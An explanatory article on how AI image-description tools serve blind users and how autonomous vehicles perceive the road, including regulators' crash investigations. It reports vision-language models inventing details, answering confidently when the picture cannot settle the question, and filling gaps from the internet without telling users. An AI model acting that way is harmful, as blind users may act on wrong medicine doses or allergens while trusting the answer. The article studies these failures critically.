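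Tests in English also overstate how well the technology works for much of the world. In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) tested nine downloadable models on questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. They then translated 500 of the questions into 34 languages. PaliGemma scored highest in English, at 75.6%, but scored 16.9% across the translations, partly because it often replied in English whatever the language of the question. Qwen2-VL had the best multilingual score, 44.9%.

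### Kinds of error, and where they hurt

In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) sort the errors into roughly four kinds: misreading, omission, fabricated detail and false confidence.

A misreading is a wrong description of something that is in the picture. Given a blurred photo of a can of kidney beans, Gemini 2.5 Flash described it as sliced strawberries in syrup, Llama as tomato soup and Molmo as turkey chilli.

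Respondents to the survey by Garg and colleagues reported omissions, where a description leaves out what the user needed, more often than any other error. On a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently), accurate descriptions without critical information averaged 3.82, while entirely made-up ones averaged 2.66. One respondent wanted the colour name on a lipstick and got all the text on the packaging except that. These figures cover only the errors that people noticed, and someone who asks for a colour will notice at once if none is given, but could mistake a made-up colour for a real one.

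Models can invent elaborate details. When shown the lid of a lemon tea capsule, Molmo described a box of butter from Land O'Lakes, an American dairy company, including slogans and a postal address in Minnesota.

A model shows false confidence when it answers a question that the picture cannot settle. In an example from Karamolegkou and colleagues, a blind person asks what a parcel says, and the model answers "Amazon" although the video does not show enough to tell. The diary study largely does not measure this kind of error, because its accuracy figures exclude the 77 questions that could not be answered. One woman interviewed for *Sighted by Default* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had noticed the problem, and complained that the AI used the internet to fill in the parts it could not see without telling her. All seven interviewees who had used AI assistants said they were frustrated by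 unreliable output.

With medicines, the most dangerous error is probably a misread name or number. A dose of 200 mg sounds as reasonable as one of 100 mg, and the two boxes may feel identical. One person in the survey by Garg and colleagues discovered a mistake only because the prescriptions were taking too long to finish, and called the pharmacy. Yet 39 of the 86 respondents said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medication label. Many photographs of medicines are also hard to read. In earlier work that Garg and colleagues cite, only 46% of 265 VizWiz pictures of medicine packaging were legible.

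Identifying a medicine is also easier than reading its whole label. Garg and colleagues found that rounded packaging alone made little difference to whether a model could name the product. But in an older test that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite, Seeing AI and OrCam, two reading tools for blind people, read every word on flat printed pages such as magazines and only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Although those tools predate current models, a test that scores only the product, the brand and the variety would not reveal a missing warning or a wrong dose.

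With food, omissions do more of the harm, since an ingredient list that leaves out the nuts sounds like the list for a food without nuts. Confusing similar foods matters too. One respondent's app identified canned pears as canned peaches, and her husband was severely allergic to peaches. Respondents seemed aware of the risk, as only 37% would mostly rely on AI alone for allergens. Garg and colleagues could not reliably score ingredient lists or expiry dates from the photographs, so their accuracy figures do not cover either.

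People have little time to check answers while traveling. In the diary study, nearly a third of the answers about where something was were wrong or partly wrong, and one participant was confused while boarding a plane because the app had misread a seat number. That kind of mistake is only an inconvenience, but on the street a confident wrong answer is worse than a refusal. Someone who hears "I can't tell" will use a cane or ask for help, while someone who hears a definite answer may walk. Even a correct answer can come too late, and one of the people Zhao and colleagues interviewed wanted obstacle warnings precise to half a second.

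### Checking an answer without sight

Blind users catch many errors. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind users in September and October 2023 about how they do this. All 26 used Seeing AI, and seven had already used Be My AI, which was just becoming available.

Most participants began by trying an app where they knew the answer or where a mistake would do no harm. One tested Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it listed brands that the bar did not sell. The participant thought the model had recognised one tequila, inferred that the bottle beside it was another and made up a name. Using the apps also taught people which errors to expect. One participant automatically corrected web addresses that an app read out as ending in "dot corn".

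But context helps only when the wrong answer sounds wrong. Seeing AI read the date 10/01 on a work document as 1 October instead of 10 January, and the participant had no reason to doubt it because 1 October was a plausible deadline.

Blind users can identify many objects by touch or hearing, though not printed details such as the expiry date on a can. When an app suggested that a package was ice pops, the owner could feel corn on the cob through the cellophane. Another participant shook cans to tell beans from corn. Someone else rejected the app's description of a shirt as "light blue" because the fabric felt like that of the lavender one.

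A sighted person can check almost any description, but participants tended to ask only about important matters or when somebody happened to be nearby. Asking can expose a wrong description, and it can also confirm a correct one that the user doubts. One teacher doubted Be My AI when it described a vending machine in the staff room, and asked a colleague, who confirmed that the machine was there.

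The same teacher checked the extension number Be My AI gave for an office phone by dialling it, and reached the school counsellor instead. Asking the app to check its own answer was less useful. When Be My AI called a white cane a hiking pole, the user asked whether it might be a white cane, and the app still said it was a hiking pole.

Checking a description takes time that people often don't have. Nearly half of the respondents in Garg and colleagues' survey needed two to four minutes just to get the information they wanted about a product, and more than half said they rarely or never checked it with a sighted person. The methods that Alharbi and colleagues collected show what skilled users can do when they suspect an error, but they may never suspect a wrong number that is plausible.

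### When two apps agree

Many people check one app against another. Sometimes this only adds to the confusion, as when one participant's two apps disagreed on whether an object was a clock or a hat. Agreement between two apps is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that apps A and B each misread 20% of labels. If their errors are independent, B misreads 20% of the labels that A misreads, so both are wrong on 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of labels. If B instead repeats three quarters of A's errors, both are wrong on 0.20 × 0.75 = 15% of labels.

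The user can hear whether the two apps agree but cannot see which one is right. These figures assume the worst case, in which two apps that are both wrong always give the same wrong answer. With independent errors, both apps are right on 64 of 100 labels and wrong on 4, so 4 of the 68 agreed answers, or about 6%, are wrong, compared with 20% for one app. With the shared errors, both are right on 75 labels and wrong on 15, so 15 of the 90 agreed answers, or about 17%, are wrong. Using both apps then takes twice as long but lowers the risk only from 20% to about 17%.

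Different apps may make the same mistake because they use closely related models. Garg and colleagues note that Seeing AI, Be My AI and ChatGPT all relied on OpenAI models of the GPT-4 class at the time of their test. A bad photograph can also lead unrelated models to the same wrong answer. One picture in the test showed a 12-pack of Sprite Zero with the word "Sprite" missing. Gemini, Llama and Molmo, from three different developers, all identified it as Pepsi, while GPT-4.1 identified it as Dr Pepper. A user who consulted the first three could have heard the same wrong brand each time.

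A second opinion is therefore more useful if it comes from a new photograph or from a source that doesn't rely on images. Some of the survey respondents used ScripTalk for medicines, which reads radio tags on the packaging.

### Hearing where the descriptions differ

Chen and colleagues built a tool that compares descriptions for the user. It sends a picture to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times each, producing nine descriptions. Another model splits these into single facts and groups those about the same thing. The user gets a merged description, which might give both "side table" and "nightstand" for one piece of furniture, with the number of each model's three descriptions that used each name. A summary lists where the descriptions agree, where they conflict and which details appear in only one.

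Fifteen blind people tried it on nine pictures, including a medicine bottle and a map. For each picture they got one description, the plain list of nine descriptions, or the merged version with its summary. They had up to four minutes to point out anything unreliable, which could be a false claim, a guess that the picture did not support or an opinion. On average, they flagged 0.53 claims per picture with one description, 2.24 with the list and 2.62 with the merged version, or 4.9 times as many as with one description.

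Most of the participants' flags were correct. With single descriptions, they correctly flagged 18 false or unsupported claims and raised 5 false alarms. With the merged version, they correctly flagged 91 and raised 13 false alarms, so false alarms made up a smaller share of all flags. Some false alarms occurred because participants doubted facts that few of the descriptions mentioned. One participant rejected a correct statement about Romania on the map because only some of the models had included it.

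The participants also rated the descriptions as less reliable once they could hear the differences. The average rating on a 7-point scale fell from 5.78 for a single description to 3.93 for the merged version. With a single description, they had little besides its tone to judge by. One woman judged a description of a chart very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", but the descriptions of that chart had among the highest numbers of factual errors in the study.

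However, the factor of 4.9 probably overstates the benefit, because nine descriptions contain more false claims to find than one does. The researchers also chose difficult pictures and asked people to look for errors, which users don't normally do. With an easy photograph, the same display might make a user doubt a correct answer. The display can reveal only disagreement, so if all nine descriptions had called the Sprite "Pepsi", the summary would have listed Pepsi as a point of agreement.

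Thirteen of the 15 found the plain list too much to take in through a screen reader, and 11 ranked the short summary first. Alharbi and colleagues asked their interviewees about a simpler signal, a confidence rating on each answer. Some thought they would know quickly from a low score that they should find a person, while others didn't want one more thing to listen to. One doubted that an app could rate its own accuracy without the original document to compare against.

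Zhao and colleagues tried to build uncertainty into the answers of VIA-Agent, an assistant that works over live video. They instructed the model to state what it is confident of, hedge uncertain information if it is critical, and leave out the rest. Nine blind and low-vision people used it to find objects and places. They succeeded about as often as with Doubao, a general-purpose Chinese assistant, but they took less time per task (92 seconds instead of 117) and trusted VIA-Agent more.

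## How does a vehicle recognise what is on the road?

An image-description app processes one photograph when a user asks, but a vehicle's perception system has to update its list of objects, lanes and signs many times a second. The list must also include each object's distance and speed, which a description usually leaves out.

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of research on attacks against vehicle perception, describes the standard design as a chain of modules. Perception identifies objects in sensor data. Planning works out where the vehicle is, forecasts what other road users will do and chooses a path. Control turns that path into steering, acceleration and braking. Each module relies on the output of the one before it, so if perception labels a pedestrian as a lamp post, planning will forecast that the pedestrian will stay still.

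### What each sensor measures

Suppose a cyclist is riding along the edge of the road at dusk, 40 metres ahead of the car.

A camera captures colour and fine detail, which lets the vehicle read street signs and tell a red traffic light from a green one. A detector finds the cyclist as it would in any photograph. Distance is harder to judge because a picture is flat. A 1.8-metre adult at 40 metres and a 0.9-metre child at 20 metres appear the same height in the image. Software can only estimate distance, using an object's usual size, the difference between two cameras' views or the way the picture changes as the car moves. Cameras also work badly in the dark and in bright light, as Fortune (2016) noted, and ice or snow can block them.

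Lidar sends out infrared laser pulses and times the reflections. Light travels 300 million metres a second, so a pulse that comes back after 0.27 microseconds has covered about 80 metres there and back, which puts the cyclist about 40 metres away. Pulses in many directions build up a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions. Waymo (2021), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, says its lidar captures the size and distance of objects up to 300 metres away in any lighting. But a point cloud has no colour and much less detail than a photograph, and lidar works less well in fog, rain and snow. Highly reflective signs can also distort the points around them. Waymo (2026) says its newest lidar is less affected by reflective signs and motorway spray.

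Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance, direction and speed. It gets the speed from the Doppler effect, in which a wave reflected by an approaching object comes back at a slightly higher frequency. Radar works in the dark, fog and rain, but its picture is coarse. If a radar can only separate objects whose directions differ by at least 2 degrees, two objects 40 metres away appear as one when they are less than 1.4 metres apart, so it could fail to distinguish a cyclist from a parked car beside them.

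Waymo (2024) reports that its current design has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, with overlapping views up to 500 metres. The design also includes microphones, which can often pick up a siren before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

### Tracking over successive frames

One camera frame shows where the cyclist is but not where they are going. A tracker links the detections from successive frames into a single object with a history. It predicts where the cyclist should be in the next frame, looks for a detection near that position and then corrects its estimate. A common method, the Kalman filter, makes the correction with this formula:

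new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the measurements get noisier. If the tracker predicts a distance of 30.0 metres, the detector measures 30.6 and K is 0.3, the new estimate is 30.18 metres.

The filter matters most for estimating speed. At 20 frames a second, a cyclist doing 5 metres a second moves 0.25 metres between frames. If each position is off by 0.1 metres, a speed calculated from two frames could be wrong by up to 4 metres a second. Averaging over many frames shrinks this error, and radar mostly avoids it by measuring speed directly. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that filters increasingly take their input from neural networks, whose outputs "carry (or should carry) uncertainty". Without a sound estimate of that uncertainty, the filter cannot set K well.

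Trackers also keep the car from braking for every false detection by waiting until an object has appeared in several frames. At 20 frames a second, a system that needs five frames takes 0.25 seconds to confirm an object. A car at 100 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time. It then needs another 48 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared.

Designers can trade some certainty for speed or reliability. Suppose a detector finds a real pedestrian in 95% of frames and reports a false one in 2%, and errors in different frames are independent. A rule that requires detection in five consecutive frames would confirm the real pedestrian only 77% of the time. Requiring detection in any four of the five raises this to 98%, and the chance of confirming a false pedestrian is still less than one in a million. In practice, errors are not independent. A shadow that looks like a person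 in one frame will probably look like one in the next, so waiting for more frames helps less than this calculation suggests.

### Prediction, planning and control

The planning module first needs the car's position, often to within centimetres. The car estimates this by combining satellite positioning with motion sensors and, in many systems, a detailed map. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's maps as a kind of memory that lets the onboard computer focus its processing on what is new, such as a temporary stop sign.

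The simplest forecast assumes the cyclist will keep the same speed and direction, which puts them 15 metres further on in three seconds. But a cyclist approaching a parked car will probably swerve around it, so a planner does better to consider several paths the cyclist could take and choose a path for the vehicle that is safe in all the likely cases. The control module then follows that path by sending commands to the computers that run the steering, motor and brakes.

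Waymo adds a separate safety system that checks every path the main software proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can overrule the software. This system could stop the car from steering into a cyclist on the list of detected objects, but it could protect a cyclist missing from the list only if it had its own access to the sensor data.

### Early and late fusion

A vehicle with several kinds of sensor has to combine their data at some point in the chain. In early fusion, the system combines raw data or basic features before it decides what is there. It first converts the lidar points into the camera's coordinates using a calibration matrix, a table of numbers that records how the two sensors sit relative to each other. Khan and colleagues write the result as

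F = [φ_img(I) ; φ_pc(T · PC)]

Here I is the image, PC the point cloud, T the calibration matrix and each φ a network that extracts features. The semicolon means the system puts the two sets of features side by side. PointPainting attaches the camera's class scores to the lidar points, so a point on the cyclist has both a position and a high score for "cyclist". *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) places this method between raw-data and feature fusion.

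Early fusion needs a lot of computing and very exact calibration. If the lidar is misaligned by one degree, its points shift 0.7 metres sideways at a distance of 40 metres, and the cyclist's score may be assigned to the parked car. Mid-level fusion, which combines features at a later stage of the network, is less sensitive to calibration errors and can need less computing, according to the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025).

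In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system matches the finished detections. The usual test uses intersection over union (IoU), the overlap measure that also scores detectors. The system projects the three-dimensional lidar box onto the camera image and treats the two boxes as one object if they overlap by more than a set threshold, τ:

IoU(Proj(b_L), b_C) > τ

Suppose both boxes for the cyclist are 40 pixels wide and 80 pixels high, and the projected lidar box, b_L, lies 10 pixels to the side of the camera box, b_C. The IoU is 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.5 the system records one cyclist. If the offset is 20 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.33, and the system does not match the camera's cyclist to the lidar's object.

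Late fusion makes it easy to replace one detector, and it can keep working when a sensor fails. But it discards weak evidence. If the camera's detector and the lidar's detector each give the cyclist a score of 0.4, and both discard anything under 0.5, no detections of the cyclist are left to match. A network that received both sets of features could have combined the two weak signals. Khan and colleagues also warn that an attacker can try to fool the rule that reconciles the sensors in the matching step.

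### A view from above

Many systems now combine data from their sensors in a bird's-eye view, a grid that represents the ground around the car. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* calls it the "workhorse" of mid-level fusion. A grid covering 100 by 100 metres in half-metre squares has 40,000 squares, and the network stores a list of features for each one.

This layout suits driving because a cyclist takes up about the same space on the grid at any distance, whereas in a camera image a distant cyclist takes up a few pixels and a near one fills much of the frame. The planner can also read the gaps between objects from the grid. Lidar and radar data already include distances, so they can be placed directly in the right squares. For cameras, the network has to estimate how far away each feature is, and a wrong estimate puts the cyclist in the wrong square. The size of the squares matters too. According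 to the survey *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025), a poorly chosen fixed division of the grid can lose local detail.

Tesla relies on cameras alone and uses a related representation called an occupancy network, which estimates from their images which parts of the space around the car are occupied. A fallen mattress counts as an obstacle even if the network has no class for mattresses.

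### End-to-end systems and language models

When separate modules process data in sequence, information is lost each time one passes its results to the next. The entry "cyclist, 40 metres, 5 metres a second" leaves out that the cyclist has just looked over their shoulder, which a human driver would take as a sign that they are about to turn. Later modules also inherit errors from earlier ones. *A Unified Perception-Language-Action Framework for Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes this criticism of fusion systems that treat perception as an isolated module, especially when an obstacle appears suddenly.

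An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs driving commands. Engineers train it on examples of driving, so it can use any detail in the picture that helps. Tesla North's *Tesla AI Chief* (2026) reports that Tesla takes this approach. However, it is hard to find out why such a network did something. After a near miss with a cyclist, engineers can check whether a modular system had the cyclist on its list of objects, but a purely end-to-end network may have no such list.

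Waymo has merged its separate models for jobs such as finding pedestrians and reading traffic lights into fewer, larger ones, but it refuses to hand the whole task to what it calls a "black box". Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car on the road has no refresh button (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

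Vehicles are starting to use vision-language models, the type of model that writes descriptions for blind users. Waymo trains one using Google's Gemini to interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision, and the model sends hints to the driving software. Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control and poor at judging space, so a faster system that combines the sensor data controls the vehicle from moment to moment.

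### Cameras alone, or with lidar and radar

Tesla removed radar from the Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and from the Model S and Model X in 2022, according to its support page. Teslarati's *Tesla replaces ultrasonic sensors with Tesla Vision on Model 3 & Y* reported that the company also began to drop its short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022, when its occupancy network could replace their data.

At a conference in early 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, gave the main reason for relying on cameras: "The self-driving problem is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem." He thinks the cameras already capture enough information and the difficulty is extracting it. Supporters add that people drive using their eyes. Cameras also cost less than lidar, and Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* argues that Tesla could build its robotaxi for a fraction of what a Waymo costs if the approach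 works.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claims that extra sensors make a car less safe. In a post quoted by Electrek (2025), he asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He called this problem sensor contention and said it was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel. By February 2026, Waymo said it was driving without a human driver on a growing network of freeways.

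Waymo says its sensors make up for each other's weaknesses. "Cameras are incredible, but they aren't enough," the company writes in its ten lessons. Lidar captures the geometry of the scene, cameras help identify what is in it, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain or fog. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, argues in Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) that a system with "weak sensing" reaches a safety limit well before it outperforms humans by a wide margin. Waymo also says that lidar and radar have become much cheaper.

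Musk's question is fair, because a bad rule for settling disagreements can make two sensors worse than one. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of pedestrians, independently. A car that brakes only when both detect a pedestrian misses 9.75%, nearly twice the camera's rate alone. A car that brakes when either detects one misses 0.25%, but it also brakes for both sensors' false alarms. Fusion networks can do better than either rule by learning when each sensor is reliable, for instance by giving the camera less weight in the dark. Removing the lidar leaves the camera's errors in place, with no other sensor to reveal them.

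Elluswamy's claim that the cameras capture enough information looks weakest at night. In October 2026, according to DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*, Musk said that detecting objects such as cats in low light was still one of the main obstacles to longer night hours for Tesla's robotaxis. If a grey cat on grey tarmac barely changes the pixel values, better software has little to extract, whereas lidar emits its own light. Even so, Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reports, from Tesla's own figures, 862,000 miles driven at night with no safety employee aboard between January and October.

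Waymo's 200 million miles show that a car with three kinds of sensor can run a driverless service at scale. Waymo overstates its case when it says that its data also settle whether a car with only cameras could do so. Tesla's total by 18 October was 3.1 million miles, too few for a good comparison of rare events such as deaths.

### What is on the road in late 2026

Waymo runs the largest driverless service in the United States. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October and reportedly wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Earlier in the year it was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, and it now operates in 15 markets (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). At the end of October it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco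 Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also combines cameras with lidar and radar (Jacobs, *Tesla's robotaxi vision faces a reality check from Waymo's head start*).

Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras. In September, Tesla opened public rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, and it added Dallas on 19 November. *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* (Kothari) lists six more cities in Texas and Florida where the company uses the Model Y. In the Bay Area, a driver supervises each car because of California's rules.

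On 17 November, Texas's register listed 1,507 Tesla vehicles and 1,321 Waymo vehicles for driverless operation, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), which notes that a registered car is not necessarily carrying passengers.

Most camera-only Teslas are customer-owned cars, which offer only driver assistance. That may soon change for a few buyers, as Tesla has invited selected customers to order a Cybercab for private use, with the first deliveries planned for December. However, Kothari notes that it is unclear how a car without a steering wheel or pedals will meet federal safety standards.

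## When does road perception fail without an attacker?

A vehicle can hit something because its perception system missed the object, or because its planning software chose the wrong action for an object the system had detected. The repairs differ, because a better detector won't help a car that detects a stop signal and drives on anyway. Public crash records often don't show which failure occurred.

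### Rare objects, odd poses and bad light

Training lowers a network's average error, so it improves recognition of common sights the most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million training pictures each show one vehicle, and 50 of those vehicles are overturned lorries. A network that misses all 50 lorries but finds every other vehicle still finds 99.995% of them. If it also misses 10,000 ordinary cars at dusk, correcting those misses will improve the average 200 times as much as correcting the lorry misses.

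Engineers can add more pictures of a rare object, such as an overturned lorry, to the training data, but only if they think of that object. There are also many kinds of rare object. If there are 10,000 kinds and a car meets each one once in 100 million miles on average, it will meet one of them about every 10,000 miles, which is less than a year's driving for many people.

A detector can miss even a common object in an unusual pose, because a network learns combinations of features. Most training pictures of pedestrians show the head above the shoulders and the shoulders above the legs. Someone lying in the road has the same parts in a different arrangement, so the detector's score might drop from 0.9 to 0.3, low enough for the system to discard the box. An occupancy network still has to pick the object out from the image, even though it does not need to name it.

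A change of country can have a similar effect. The Swedish article *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* (Dagens PS) reports that Teslas can have difficulty with speed limits and road signs, based on tests in Belgium and Denmark, and that one car in Copenhagen drove onto a cycle path. The article gives no cause, so unfamiliar signs are only one possible explanation.

Bad light removes information before the network processes the image. Each pixel has a maximum value, 255 in an ordinary image file. If low sun pushes both the sky and the back of a white lorry to 255, the edge between them disappears. A window of weights that detects vertical edges then gives 0, as it would for a blank wall.

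Fog weakens contrast with distance. A standard formula is

C(d) = C₀ × e^(−3d/V)

where C₀ is the object's contrast at close range, d its distance and V the visibility, defined as the distance at which only 5% of the contrast remains. If visibility is 100 metres, a car 50 metres ahead keeps 22% of its contrast and a car 90 metres ahead keeps 7%.

A driver travelling at 100 km/h needs about 90 metres to stop, including 42 metres covered during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. In thick fog, a warning given when an obstacle appears is therefore too late, so the system has to warn the driver beforehand that its cameras are impaired.

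### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. NHTSA opened an investigation into it on 17 October 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in poor visibility. In one, a Model Y killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. Two vehicles had collided on Interstate 17 just after 5 p.m. and blocked the left lane, according to KQED. NHTSA sought to learn whether FSD could detect poor visibility and respond properly, whether similar crashes had happened, and what Tesla's software updates had changed.

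NHTSA closed this first stage on 18 March 2026. Its report, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes found by then, with one death and one injury. The findings centre on what Tesla calls degradation detection, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver. Tesla introduced it in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar.

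NHTSA's later questions about training data and decision thresholds suggest that this software is a trained classifier. If so, it faces the usual trade-off between misses and false alarms. A low threshold would trigger warnings in light mist so often that drivers would ignore them, while a high one would leave drivers without a warning in real danger. The software also has to detect poor visibility from the cameras' own images, and a road where fog hides a stopped car can look much like an empty road.

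In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found similar crashes in Tesla's answers, and in each of those FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The fault was therefore mainly one of recognition, because the system missed both the vehicle and the impairment of its cameras.

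Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. It told the agency that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which doesn't mean it would have prevented them. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine crashes.

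NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on the day it closed the first stage. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The investigation grew from about 2.4 million vehicles to 3.2 million, and NHTSA added six recent incidents for review. The agency stated that the warning software raised concerns "both as originally deployed and later updated", although it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The Republic reported that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the upgrade.

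Software updates can help cars detect blocked cameras. NHTSA closed a separate investigation into a feature that lets owners move their Teslas remotely after the company released six updates to improve this detection. Further updates reduced the number of blockages the software missed in wet and snowy conditions, according to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla's Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk*. However, NHTSA said it closed the case because incidents were rare and minor, so the closure doesn't prove that the updates solved the problem. Dirt on a lens also stays from one frame to the next, which probably makes it easier to detect than a sudden bank of dust.

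### The "Radar Saves Us" document

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, contains 24 requests for information. The fourth concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had given the agency earlier in the investigation. NHTSA asked for the messages, test records and safety assessments behind the document, and an explanation of how it relates to design changes.

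The document is not public, but NHTSA has it and wrote that it appears "particularly relevant" to the design changes and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. This is better evidence than Electrek's inference from the title that the document almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar catches things cameras miss. Electrek is guessing, since the title could just as well belong to one team's argument or to a study of a single situation.

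In private messages that Electrek published, Elon Musk explained why he dropped radar. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. He argued that ordinary radar added more noise than signal to what the cameras already provided. Electrek's reporter pointed out that high-resolution radars did exist, but Musk did not respond to that point.

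Several of the other requests also concern what the cameras can do and what drivers believe about them:

- NHTSA asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.
- It asked for tests of "direct photon counting", which Tesla had said in April 2025 eliminates the effect of glare. If this means giving the network the sensor's raw readings, as the name suggests, it could recover detail that ordinary image processing loses in glare. It could not recover light that fog or dust had scattered.
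- It asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime.
- It quoted 15 public statements and asked if each one implied more capability than the system has. One was Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

According to the same letter, the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. A driver who believes the whiteout claim has little reason to take over when the road is no longer visible.

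Tesla had until 12 August to reply. On 5 August it asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the requests, including the one about the radar document, because the material would take longer to collect. NHTSA agreed the next day and moved those deadlines to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the investigation as under way.

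### Why cars hit stopped vehicles

Such crashes also happen in good weather. On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai, which sells a device that drivers install in ordinary cars to run openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that cars with the device hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane in five crashes. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four injured a total of 11 others. The investigation covers about 30,000 devices.

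Lambert quotes NHTSA's preliminary view that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". This leaves open whether the software missed the vehicles or detected them and failed to brake. NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on in several of the crashes, but engineers would need the devices' logs to tell which failure occurred. The logs might show whether the model had detected a vehicle ahead.

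In one of the fatal crashes, a Toyota RAV4 hit a stopped emergency vehicle on a highway in Louisiana in February 2026. Comma reported that the device appeared to be running third-party software. Anyone can modify open-source code, so a fault in one car may be absent from another with the same hardware.

Driver-assistance systems have had trouble with stopped vehicles for years. NHTSA began investigating Tesla's older Autopilot system in 2021 after 11 reports of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. It closed the case in 2024 after finding 467 crashes involving Autopilot, with 54 injuries and 14 deaths, according to Fortune (2024). Those totals cover all the Autopilot crashes it found, not only those into stopped vehicles.

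Stopped vehicles are hard to detect partly because of how radar works. Radar measures relative speed, and a stopped vehicle approaches a moving car at the same speed as every sign, bridge and barrier. At 100 metres, a coarse radar cannot tell a car stopped in the lane from a sign beside it. If the system ignores such reflections to avoid braking for signs, it may hit a stopped car. A camera can tell the two apart in good light, but the image of a distant stopped car hardly grows from one frame to the next, which makes its distance hard to judge.

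An NHTSA investigation found that Ford's BlueCruise, another driver-assistance system, could falsely detect stationary objects at longer distances, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature*. In early 2024, Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. In Philadelphia, a car ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the stopped vehicles. NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that neither the driver nor the system braked or steered before the impact. A car ahead can hide a stopped vehicle until the last moment, and a tracker that waits for several frames then delays the response when little time is left.

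NTSB (2026) concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes, but their failure to catch the error does not excuse it. A crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026 may be another example. A Tesla drove through a freeway closure and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active.

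It can also be hard to tell whether perception failed when software, rather than a person, was driving. NHTSA is investigating crashes in Dallas and Austin by cars from Avride, a company that develops automated vehicles. It reviewed videos that show the cars changing lanes into other cars and failing to slow or stop for slow or stopped vehicles. The videos cannot show whether the software had detected those vehicles.

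### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally wait when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm to let children on or off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta passed a bus that had its lights flashing and its arm out. NHTSA wrote that the car "failed to remain stopped", which suggests that it had stopped and then moved off again. If so, the cause was more likely a wrong decision than a missed object.

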